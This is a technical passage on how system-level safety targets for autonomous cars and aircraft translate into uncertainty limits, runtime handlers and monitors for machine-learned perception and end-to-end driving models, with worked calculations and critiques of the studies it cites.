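Safety targets usually refer to an hour, a flight or a distance, while an estimator gives a probability per output. A network with ten outputs a second produces 36,000 an hour. At an uncertainty of 0.00001, the expected number of wrong outputs is at most

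36,000 × 0.00001 = 0.36 per hour

or about one every 2.8 hours.

Vasudevan and colleagues state that the probability of a catastrophic event at ASIL D must be below 10⁻⁸ per driving hour. At 36,000 outputs per hour, that gives a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per output. Proving this at 99.99% confidence would take about 33 trillion error-free test readings. But this calculation treats every wrong output as a catastrophe, when most don't lead to one. It also applies the 10⁻⁸ figure to software, although in ISO 26262 the figure is a target for random hardware failures and has no counterpart for software.

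A meaningful comparison requires several more quantities. The table shows how they might reduce the 0.36, with made-up values.

| What engineers must know | Assumed value | Resulting events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs and uncertainty of each | 36,000 and 0.00001 | 0.36 |
| Share of errors in situations where they can do harm | 1 in 100 | 0.0036 |
| Share of these that last long enough to change how the car moves | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000036 |
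| Share of these that other safety functions fail to catch | 1 in 100 | 0.000000036 |

The result is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, still above the target of 10⁻⁸, which also has to cover other components. Each factor also needs its own evidence. The second row, for instance, would be too optimistic if the network errs more often in crowded streets than on empty ones. The third depends heavily on whether errors occur singly or in clusters.

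Pai does this conversion in reverse for the aircraft system that detects "No Entry" signs. A missing alert has only minor effects, because the pilot is also looking for the signs, so the overall limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An average flight involves two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation in which the aircraft nears a sign.

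The network has several chances to see each sign. It has to detect the sign from up to 85 metres away, at a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots. The pilot's three-second reaction and the braking use up about 66 metres, which leaves a little over a second for detection. The system evaluates 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, the probability of missing the sign is

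P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a p of about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that fails on one image in ten can thus be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

This result depends strongly on treating the 12 images as independent. Under that assumption, a target 1,000 times as strict would lower the permitted miss rate per image only from 12.4% to about 4.4%. If the network instead detects each sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 10% per image means the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He uses the assumption only to set the requirements and wants testers to verify them, including the limit for whole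 signs, on data with realistic dependence. His calculation also leaves out false detections, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic.

The architecture also affects how much of the target the network must meet. Fenn and colleagues describe a common aviation design in which a simple monitor must meet the highest assurance level, A, while the complex function it checks needs to meet only level C. Without a monitor, the network must meet the whole requirement itself, which they consider acceptable only for functions with minimal safety requirements. They found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rate of a learned component. They report that Cluzeau and colleagues claimed in 2020 to do this for a safety-critical aviation function but withheld essential parts of the method. Pai's later work derives what a network must achieve, which is different from proving that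 it does.

### Limits that change with the situation

The limit on uncertainty can vary by situation, since the same error is more dangerous in some situations than in others. Groß and colleagues propose this for a vehicle that follows another closely. A rear-end collision is less severe at very low speed, so designers could write separate safety goals for low and high speed, with different integrity levels and limits on uncertainty.

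ISO 26262 requires engineers to ensure that the level of detail in their list of driving situations doesn't cause an "inappropriate lowering of the ASIL", in a clause quoted by Groß and colleagues. Suppose a car spends 12% of its driving time close behind another vehicle. Engineers commonly rate situations that take up more than 10% of driving time as E4, so a hazard with S3 and C3 gets level D. If they divide this situation by weather, light and type of road into 20 smaller ones, each takes up 0.6% of driving time. Situations under 1% are typically rated E2, so the same hazard now gets level B in all 20. The developers can then work to a much less demanding level even though the car and its errors haven't changed.

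Dividing a situation is justified where severity or controllability really differs, as with speed. Engineers who use numerical limits can also check that the parts add up. If the car spends a share t_s of its time in situation s and produces r_s harmful events per hour there, then the total has to stay within the overall limit R:

Σ t_s · r_s ≤ R

The gain from a variable limit may be modest. Groß and colleagues simulated two commercial vehicles at 60 to 80 km/h, in which the rear vehicle has to estimate the front one's grip. They assumed that a driver supervises the system half of the time, and set the acceptable uncertainty at 10⁻⁵ during supervision and 10⁻⁶ otherwise. In their best design, the variable limit reduced the average safe distance from the 10.6 metres needed with a constant limit to 10.4 metres, or by less than 3%.

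The effect is probably small because they assume that the friction values follow a normal distribution. In that distribution, an error probability of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a margin of 4.3 standard deviations and 10⁻⁶ to one of 4.8, so making the limit ten times as strict widens the margin by only half a standard deviation. The limit would matter more if extreme errors were more common than this distribution implies.

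Supervision probably does not justify a more lenient limit here either. At 70 km/h a vehicle covers 10.4 metres in about half a second, while Groß and colleagues use 0.8 seconds as a human-like reaction time, so a driver could hardly correct an error at that distance.

### Calculating the risk while driving

A designer who sets limits in advance has to anticipate the situations and assume something close to the worst in each. With dynamic risk assessment, the vehicle assesses the risk of its current situation instead. *SINADRA* (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment; Reich and Trapp, 2020) proposes a framework for this. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to imitate how people judge risk from incomplete knowledge.

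The system first identifies the type of situation. A Bayesian network then estimates what other road users intend to do, using clues that appear before their movement changes. From these intentions the system predicts possible paths, and from the paths it calculates the risk of each action that the car could take. In simplified form, for every possible behaviour b of another person,

P(accident | action) = Σ P(b | clues) · P(accident | b, action)

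Suppose a child stands at the kerb. The chance that the child will run into the road might be 0.1% normally and 5% if a ball has just rolled across. The camera reports a ball, but there is a 20% chance that the report is wrong. The probability that the child runs is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 4%. If a running child leads to an accident in 60% of cases at 50 km/h and 10% at 30 km/h, the accident risk is about 2.4% at the higher speed and 0.4% at the lower one.

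The 20% in this example is an uncertainty estimate for perception. Groß and colleagues suggest feeding such estimates into SINADRA's networks, so that the accident probability accounts for both what people might do and what the car might have failed to detect. They regard the framework as an alternative to adjusting the limit on each output. The framework makes better use of the estimate, because an uncertain detection of a ball matters only to the extent that it changes the risk.

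Reich and Trapp intend the framework to balance the remaining risk against driving performance, particularly where the worst case doesn't apply. Fraunhofer IESE's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* describes a project with Hitachi that applies the principle in warehouses, where mobile robots work among people. The project replaces fixed worst-case assumptions, such as those about how people move, with knowledge of the current situation.

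With dynamic risk assessment, a person still has to choose the permitted probability of violating a safety constraint. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses SINADRA to forecast what another road user will do. A controller then plans the car's movements so that the probability of a violation doesn't exceed the chosen limit. If a violation occurs anyway, an emergency braking system takes over.

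The approach is also hard to reconcile with ISO 26262's restriction on dividing situations too finely, because it treats almost every moment as a separate situation. This need not lower the overall standard of safety if the risks still add up to an acceptable total, but that total is only as accurate as the probabilities in the Bayesian network. Someone has to establish, for example, whether children follow balls in 5% of cases or 20%. An error in recognising the situation can also be worse than an ordinary perception error, because a car that fails to detect a school may drive less cautiously where caution is needed.

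### Targets in standards and regulations

Three documents are relevant to a car with a learned component. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault, because the intended function performs badly in some conditions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, complements both for artificial intelligence. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers first decide which parts of the system they can treat under ISO 26262 as it stands. The AI system and its models then fall under ISO/PAS 8800.

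ISO 26262 contains no number that engineers could use as a network's acceptable uncertainty. ISO 21448 comes closer. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, it requires developers to reduce the known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the residual risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reports that the standard's example of an acceptance criterion is a number of collisions per distance due to late or missed detection. This target is probabilistic, but it applies to the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

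ISO/PAS 8800 covers the component itself. ISO's contents list for the final draft includes sections on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, deriving safety requirements to manage uncertainty, and designing metrics and thresholds. Developers use the specification to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they derive the requirements from sources including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its inputs, and the weaknesses that appear in operation.

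*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a gap between these documents. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already used the other two standards to break down the vehicle's risk criterion into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this isn't the case for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under certain conditions and ask a person to take over when necessary. If so, developers have the least guidance on converting harm per hour into errors per output. ISO's planned addition, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, would have set general requirements, but it seems to have stalled. In March 2026 it reached stage 00.98, ISO's code for an abandoned proposal.

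Aviation has a similar gap, although it starts from clearer numbers. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. According to Pai, it proposes relating a system's numerical safety objectives to the performance metrics of its learned models, but doesn't make clear how developers should derive valid requirements from an objective. In a 2026 conference paper, EASA likewise calls for a clear link between AI assurance and the aviation safety assessment.

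Concept papers are guidance, and binding requirements are still in preparation. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA's summary describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that the agency expects to maintain the current level of safety. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA had also extended its concept paper to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which a person may not be present.

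### Who sets the limit and who answers for it

In aviation, regulators set the maximum acceptable probability of a failure of a given severity, and aircraft developers divide that probability among the components. Car manufacturers decide more of this themselves. They rate the hazards, choose the acceptance criterion and, according to Vasudevan and colleagues, demonstrate to an authority that the product meets its safety requirements.

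A supplier who sells a network with an uncertainty wrapper can take responsibility for the claim that the network's error rate in rain is at most 1.7%, because tests can refute that claim. Whether 1.7% is low enough depends on the car's speed, brakes and other safety functions, so the manufacturer, who knows the whole vehicle, should make that judgement rather than the supplier. The authority that approves the car shares responsibility for the level of risk, particularly towards pedestrians, who never agreed to it.

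Authorities can also limit risk without setting an acceptable error probability. The international rules for automated lane keeping, introduced in June 2020, originally restricted the system to 60 km/h and to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The speed limit makes accidents less severe, and the road restriction prevents most encounters with the people an error would be most likely to kill. Both restrictions apply regardless of how often the network is wrong, and an inspector can check them without labelled images.

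## Adapting the system's behaviour to the estimate

Once designers have chosen an acceptable level of uncertainty, some component has to apply that limit while the machine is running. Groß and colleagues call this component an uncertainty handler and place it between perception and decision. It receives an output and its uncertainty, and passes on a value that is safe to act on. The planner can then use this value like any other, without handling probabilities.

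### Four handlers from two choices

Groß and colleagues derive four handlers from two design choices. The first is whether the handler receives a single value x with the uncertainty u that x has the dangerous failure mode, or a function u(x) that gives this uncertainty for every possible value. The second is whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed or depends on the situation.

| | Fixed limit | Limit that depends on the situation |
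|---|---|---|
| One value and its uncertainty | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
| Uncertainty for every value | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

The uncertainty supervisor compares u with the limit. If u is within the limit, the supervisor passes x on unchanged. Otherwise it replaces x with a default, such as the worst value that can occur in the intended conditions. The adaptive supervisor also takes an input y, which describes the situation, and uses it to set the limit before making the same comparison.

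The safety margin selector searches u(x) for the least cautious value whose uncertainty is within the limit and passes that value on, regardless of the model's top-ranked value. The adaptive selector does the same after setting the limit from y.

Suppose the sign reader gives a probability of 98.5% for "80", 1.4% for "50" and 0.1% for "30", the lowest limit it knows. The dangerous failure is reading the limit too high, so the uncertainty of each output is the probability that the true limit is lower: 1.5% for 80, 0.1% for 50 and zero for 30. If the acceptable uncertainty is 0.2%, the supervisor rejects 80 and outputs 30, while the selector outputs 50. If the designers accept 2% on an empty country road, both output 80 there.

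The selector avoids an unnecessary drop to 30, but it needs more evidence because engineers have to justify the uncertainty of every value it might choose, not only of the network's answer. With an uncertainty wrapper, this would probably mean calculating a separate bound for each candidate speed limit.

### Keeping a safe distance in a platoon

Groß and colleagues tried the handlers on platooning, in which commercial vehicles follow each other closely. The following vehicle must be able to stop in time even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. They take the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017:

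d = v_F·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_F + a·ρ)² / (2·b_F) − v_L² / (2·b_L)

The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance. The follower starts at speed v_F, may accelerate at a during the reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b_F. The last term is the leader's braking distance from speed v_L at deceleration b_L. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

If the leader's brakes are strong enough to use all the available grip, its maximum deceleration is b_L = g·μ, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road. A conventional controller assumes the highest possible friction, here 1.1. A learned model could instead estimate the actual friction, which would let the follower drive closer when the leader can't brake as hard.

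The dangerous error is again estimating the friction too low, because the follower then underestimates how hard the leader can brake and keeps too little distance. The uncertainty u(μ) is the probability that the true friction is higher than μ.

For a worked case, let both vehicles travel at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a possible acceleration of 2 m/s². The published list of constants omits the follower's braking. A value of 6.4 m/s² is a reasonable assumption, because it reproduces the difference between the published results for short and long reaction times. The follower's stopping distance is then 1.94 + 0.01 + 30.15 = 32.1 metres, and the formula becomes

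d ≈ 32.1 − 19.3/μ

Suppose the model estimates a friction of 0.8, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. To reach an uncertainty of 0.00001, the selector has to add 4.26 standard deviations, which gives 0.8 + 4.26 × 0.02 ≈ 0.885. For 0.000001 it has to add 4.75, which gives 0.895.

| Friction value | Chance that it is too low | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
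| 0.8, the estimate without a margin | 50% | 8.0 m |
| 0.885 | 0.00001 | 10.3 m |
| 0.895 | 0.000001 | 10.6 m |
| 1.1, the worst case | 0 | 14.6 m |

A supervisor would always reject the bare estimate of 0.8, since it is too low half the time. In the simulation, the learned component therefore adds a fixed margin to the estimate before the supervisor checks the result. Groß and colleagues chose the margin that gave the shortest average distance over all situations. If the margin is 0.1, the value for the dry road in the example is 0.9. This is five standard deviations above the estimate, so the supervisor accepts it and the distance is 10.7 metres. On a wet road, with an estimate of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the value is 0.74 and its uncertainty is about 0.0004. The supervisor rejects it and falls back on 1.1, which requires 14.6 metres. The selector, with a limit of 0.00001,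 would choose 0.768, which requires 7.0 metres.

### What the simulation measured

The simulated vehicles drove in an established platoon at equal speeds. The friction was about 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.64 on wet asphalt, 0.41 on snow or wet leaves and 0.14 on ice or standing water, with other values in between. The standard deviation of the estimate rose from 0.02 on a perfect road to 0.075 on ice. Groß and colleagues assumed 300 dry days a year, 100 with light rain, 60 with snow and 5 with heavy or freezing rain. These add up to 465 days, so they make sense only as relative weights.

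The table gives the average safe distance for a fast automatic controller and for a reaction time closer to a person's.

| Handling of the friction value | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| One uncertainty for all situations, set during design | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
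| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best handler saves 4.3 metres at either reaction time, because the leader's friction doesn't affect the follower's part of the formula. The saving is 29% of the shorter distance and 13% of the longer one. Most of the gain over the supervisor comes from using the whole function u(x), which saves 2.0 metres, far more than the variable limit does.

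Groß and colleagues suggest that the 13% reduction could increase the capacity of a road by about the same amount under optimal conditions. That estimate leaves out the length of the vehicles. For articulated lorries 16.5 metres long, the distance between successive front bumpers falls from 49.9 to 45.5 metres, which makes room for 9–10% more lorries.

The benefit also depends on the model's precision. With an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the selector would have to add more than 0.4 to the estimate to reach an uncertainty of 0.00001. The result exceeds the physical maximum of 1.1, so the vehicle has to assume the worst case and the learned model brings no benefit. With a very precise model, the benefit is large and hardly depends on the choice of limit.

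The simulation measures how much distance the handlers save if the uncertainty is right. The handler receives the same distribution that determines the simulated friction, so the limit holds by construction and the simulation can't show that a real platoon would be safe. The simulation used no real friction estimator, and real errors may not follow a normal distribution so far from the average. Even a modest error in the spread has large effects. If the true standard deviation in the worked case were 0.03 instead of 0.02, the value 0.885 would be too low in about 0.2% of cases, more than 200 times as often as the limit allows. If the true friction were 0.95, the follower would need 11.8 metres but have only 10.3. If the leader then made a full emergency stop, the follower would hit it at about 16 km/h.

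The follower's own grip matters too. Braking at 6.4 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.65, which snow doesn't provide. For the follower, the dangerous error is overestimating friction, so a real controller would have to handle two uncertain inputs, one that is safer to overestimate and one that is safer to underestimate.

### Deciding whether a landing system is available

All four handlers rely on it being safe to err in one direction. This isn't true of an aircraft's sideways position, because an error to the left of the runway is as bad as one to the right. If a landing system's position estimate is too uncertain, the system can't replace it with a cautious value. The system can only report itself unavailable, and the aircraft then has to use other guidance or abort the approach.

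Researchers at Stanford and the Airbus company A³ describe a camera-based system of this kind in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the image. For each corner it outputs a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate, each with a standard deviation.
2. The software looks for the aircraft position and orientation from which the real corners would appear at those pixels. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 2 pixels counts a quarter as much as one with 1 pixel, so a blurred corner has less influence but isn't lost.
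3. The software calculates where the corners should appear from that position and compares this with the network's coordinates.

The third step is necessary because the network may be badly wrong on unfamiliar images and still predict small standard deviations. The researchers adapted the check from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find faulty satellite signals. If r_i is the remaining difference for coordinate i, and σ_i its predicted standard deviation, the check calculates

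S = Σ (r_i / σ_i)²

Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. If the errors have the predicted spread, the probability that S exceeds a value s by chance is about e^(−s/2). The designers would set the threshold on S at 13.8 for a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

The team trained its networks on 10,093 runway images and validated them on 1,261 others. The three versions had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. With the threshold of 13.8, errors 20% larger than predicted would raise the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.8%, or from one every 33 seconds to one every 4 seconds on average at 30 images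 per second. Increasing the standard deviations too much makes S smaller, so real faults can stay below the threshold.

The researchers tested fault detection by imitating an error they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the wrong corners and the correct ones, and the values of S for these faults were clearly separate from the normal ones. The test covered only one large, artificial fault. The check can't detect errors that move all the corners to where they would appear from another aircraft position. The paper also doesn't report how often the system would have been available, so an airline can't tell whether it would be useful in poor visibility, when pilots need it most.

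### A detector that reports more pedestrians in poor images

Another option, between using an output and refusing it, is to change how readily the system reports a danger. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) do this for pedestrian detection in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*. An object detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score and discards those below a threshold, which is normally fixed. Their system lowers the threshold when the image quality is poor.

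It first calculates properties of the image such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. A small second network, trained on the same properties of the training images, estimates how usual the combination is. If q is the logarithm of this estimate, the threshold is

t = ½ + ½ · tanh(0.15 · (q − 33)), but at most 0.7

The threshold stays at 0.7 when q is about 36 or higher, but falls to 0.5 at q = 33 and 0.08 at q = 25. In tests, darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a defective shutter all reduced q, though at different rates.

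Kees and colleagues compared this with a fixed threshold of 0.7 on American driving images, using two common detectors. Recall is the share of pedestrians found, and precision is the share of detections that are correct.

| Detector | Threshold | Average recall per image | Average precision per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | Fixed | 42.8% | 99.6% |
| YOLOv11 | Depends on image quality | 47.4% | 98.4% |
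| DETR | Fixed | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| DETR | Depends on image quality | 62.7% | 34.9% |

With the lower thresholds, YOLOv11's recall improved in 377 images and its precision fell in only 25. This is a good trade if missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking unnecessarily, as Kees and colleagues assume. They add that a second sensor can check a reported pedestrian but not a missed one. However, YOLOv11 still missed more than half the pedestrians in an average image.

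It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from measuring image quality, because the published results don't include a comparison with a fixed threshold of 0.5, which would also have found more pedestrians. The degraded mode also applies to many ordinary images. The value 33 is roughly the median for the training images, so about half of ordinary images get a threshold of 0.5 or less.

If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the losses from a needless stop and from a collision would determine the threshold, and a dirty lens doesn't change those losses. Lowering the threshold makes sense as a correction for scores that fall too far in poor images. But image quality is only a rough guide to how large the correction should be, and the formula doesn't tie the correction to a measured error rate.

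When the image is completely corrupted, the threshold falls to almost zero and the detector always reports a pedestrian, so the car never sets off. Kees and colleagues connect this with a paradox of automated driving, that the safest vehicle is one that doesn't drive.

### When too many vehicles are cautious at once

An autonomous car cannot make itself perfectly safe by stopping in traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests came so quickly that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

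AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, so other drivers had to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or during a fire. Some of the robotaxis also blocked each other, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that such gridlock may be hard to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent.

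Waymo introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. Asking for help causes little disruption when one car does it on a normal day, but much more when a whole fleet does it at once. Designers who calculate the loss from stopping for a single car will therefore choose a limit that is too strict for a city-wide power cut.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This resembles the situation input of an adaptive supervisor, although the company doesn't explain how its cars decide when to ask. This kind of adaptive limit can reduce needless stops, but the designers have to anticipate the relevant situation.

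A more general way to avoid needless caution is to ignore uncertainty that wouldn't change the plan. Whether an object two lanes away is a bag or a stone doesn't matter if the car would keep its course in either case. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) turns this into a calculation. The car simulates several plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much its plan could improve on average. It queries a slower, more powerful model in the cloud only if the expected gain is large enough. The method depends on the simulated versions covering the real scene. If the object is a crouching child and none of the versions includes a child, the calculation will show little to gain from querying the cloud model.

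### End-to-end models with nothing to handle

The handlers also need an intermediate value, such as a speed limit or a friction coefficient, that they can inspect and replace. An end-to-end driving model may not provide one, because it is a single network that learns to turn camera images and other inputs directly into a planned path or steering and braking commands. *RT-VLA* (2026) notes that conventional end-to-end models typically represent their decisions only as trajectories, waypoints or low-level controls. If such a model misreads a speed limit of 50 as 80, it outputs no speed limit value for a handler to correct.

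Fenn and colleagues count end-to-end learning among the designs without a monitor. Developers have several ways to get something to check.

One option is to train the whole system end to end but still make it output intermediate values. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes models that output only actions from those whose training also includes perception tasks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model of the second kind. Its parts exchange numerical codes that have no fixed meaning for people, but it also outputs objects and road elements, which Waymo uses to validate the driving while the car is on the road. *SUPER-AD* (2025) goes further and labels areas of the road as drivable, not drivable or uncertain. Its planner uses the uncertain areas as guidance instead of excluding them, which should avoid some needless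 detours. Handlers can work with values like these, but even correct values protect the car only if its final path depends on them.

A system can also measure uncertainty in the planned path itself. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible path. The model generates 128 candidate paths for the same scene, each from a different sample of noise, and the car follows one of them. If the variance of the paths' speeds exceeds a limit, a rule sets the target speed to zero. This is in effect an uncertainty supervisor for the action, with braking as the default. The system runs only slightly slower than the one it builds on, processing 29 images per second instead of 33.

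The rule was tested in the CARLA driving simulator on two sets of routes. LAV uses towns absent from the training data, while Longest6 has longer routes and denser traffic. Each value in the table is an average of 27 evaluations, for a variance limit of 0.4. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

| Routes | Braking rule | Collisions with vehicles per km | Timeout rate | Route completed | Driving score |
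|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | Off | 0.37 | 0.04 | 98.7% | 76.4 |
| LAV | On | 0.32 | 0.07 | 98.9% | 78.1 |
| Longest6 | Off | 1.10 | 0.16 | 91.8% | 62.6 |
| Longest6 | On | 1.02 | 0.20 | 90.1% | 61.9 |

Collisions fell on both sets of routes, but the car ran out of time more often. In dense traffic, the delays outweighed the gain in safety, and the driving score fell. Wintel and colleagues checked whether the car was safer only because it was slower. Reducing its speed everywhere gave a similar score on LAV but caused more timeouts, which suggests that the rule makes the car brake at better moments.

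The evidence for any benefit is weak, though. The scores varied by 4 to 6 points between evaluations, so chance could easily explain a difference of 1.7. With a stricter variance limit of 0.3, the collision rate on Longest6 was 1.11, no better than without the rule. The paper also states that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames, which is fewer than seven frames. Braking in so few frames could hardly prevent the roughly four collisions per evaluation that the table implies, so either the percentage is a misprint or the difference is mostly due to chance.

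Disagreement between candidate paths also doesn't measure the probability of error. At a gap in traffic, half the candidates might go and half might wait, and both could be safe. But all 128 candidates might agree on driving into a pedestrian whom the network has missed. Of the 100 most uncertain moments in one evaluation, 83 involved other road users, but only 7 included a collision and another 9 included some other unsafe behaviour. Wintel and colleagues don't expect a fixed variance limit to work in general.

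Some newer models output explanations in words, so a monitor can also check whether the explanation matches the planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA that outputs a short explanation, such as slowing down for a red light, followed by a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Of 150 explanations, 50 were unreliable, mostly because they referred to something that was not there or that the images did not support. Among the other 100, the path contradicted or departed from the explanation in 26 cases. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones.

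A perfect detector of inconsistency would thus have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, but it would also have rejected 19 of the safe ones, about a fifth. The real monitors made further errors, even after people had removed the unreliable explanations by hand, which no one can do in a moving car. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to everyday driving. They conclude that checking for inconsistency alone isn't enough to monitor safety. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that verbal explanations can conceal how a model chooses its actions.

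A model like *AutoE2E* (2026) provides none of these signals. It has no language component to give an explanation, and it always produces the same output for the same input, so it gives no spread of candidate paths. Engineers could still run several such models as an ensemble, or put a wrapper around one to estimate how often its paths are unsafe in rain or darkness. To label data for the wrapper, they would have to define an unsafe path, which is harder than defining the correct class of a road sign.

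The remaining option is to check the proposed path with a separate system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that purely end-to-end models risk failures that nobody can explain, and describes an onboard layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president makes the same case against competitors that rely on a single end-to-end system. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument and doesn't publish how often the layer intervenes or how many interventions are unnecessary. The layer also uses learned components, so its errors need the same treatment as those of the model it checks.

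NVIDIA combines an end-to-end system with a parallel conventional one in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. *Nvidia at CES autonomous driving full stack push and Vera Rubin*, from the technology site TechDefused, reports that a "policy and safety evaluator" determines which is active at any moment. This is close to a Simplex architecture, and the car's availability depends on how readily the evaluator switches. If it switches at any sign of uncertainty, the conventional system does most of the driving and the learned one adds little, but requiring clear evidence of danger may leave the conventional system too little time to stop.

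## Combining uncertainties across components and over time

A car seldom acts on a single output. A car driving past a school needs the speed limit, the gap to the car ahead and the positions of people nearby, and it receives new values for each several times a second. Even correct uncertainty estimates for all these outputs don't determine how likely the car is to do something dangerous, because they don't include how often the errors coincide. Suppose the camera and the map each give too high a limit in 1% of places, and the car adopts the lower of the two values. The car almost never speeds if the errors occur in different places, but it speeds in up to 1% of places if both sources tend to be wrong where roadworks have just changed the limit.

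### A budget for each variable or one limit at the end

The simplest way to control the total is an uncertainty budget. The designers fix the acceptable uncertainty for a manoeuvre and give each variable a share. If they accept a probability of 0.00001 that any of five variables is dangerously wrong, each might get 0.000002, and an uncertainty handler checks it against that limit. This is safe because

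P(at least one is wrong) ≤ u₁ + u₂ + … + u₅

holds however the errors depend on each other. A budget also suits the way companies divide their work. A supplier can replace one component, show that it stays within its share, and leave the rest of the calculation alone.

The drawback is that the unused part of one variable's share can't go to another. If four of the variables have an uncertainty of 0.0000001 and the fifth has 0.000004, the total is 0.0000044, less than half of what the designers accept. The handler still rejects the fifth variable because it exceeds its share. Designers can give it a larger share, but the best division changes with the situation. The camera may need a larger share in rain, and the satellite position may need one between tall buildings.

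Safety margins also add up under a budget. Suppose a car has to stop before a crossing, and the distance to it depends on the car's position and on the map. The errors in position and map follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 metres, and the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance of stopping too late. With a budget, they allot half of that chance to each error, which requires a margin of 4.89 standard deviations for each, or 3.4 metres in total.

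The alternative is to propagate the uncertainties, which means calculating the distribution of the final quantity and applying a single limit to it. If the two errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres, so a margin of 4.75 × 0.5 ≈ 2.4 metres is enough and the car can stop a metre closer.

Almost all of that gain depends on the two errors being independent. If they always rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 0.7 metres and the margin is 3.3 metres, hardly less than with the budget. To use propagation, engineers therefore need information that a budget doesn't require: the whole distribution of each error, including its rare extremes; how the variables jointly affect the outcome; and how they depend on each other. When a supplier changes one component, the engineers have to check the whole calculation again.

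### Errors with a shared cause

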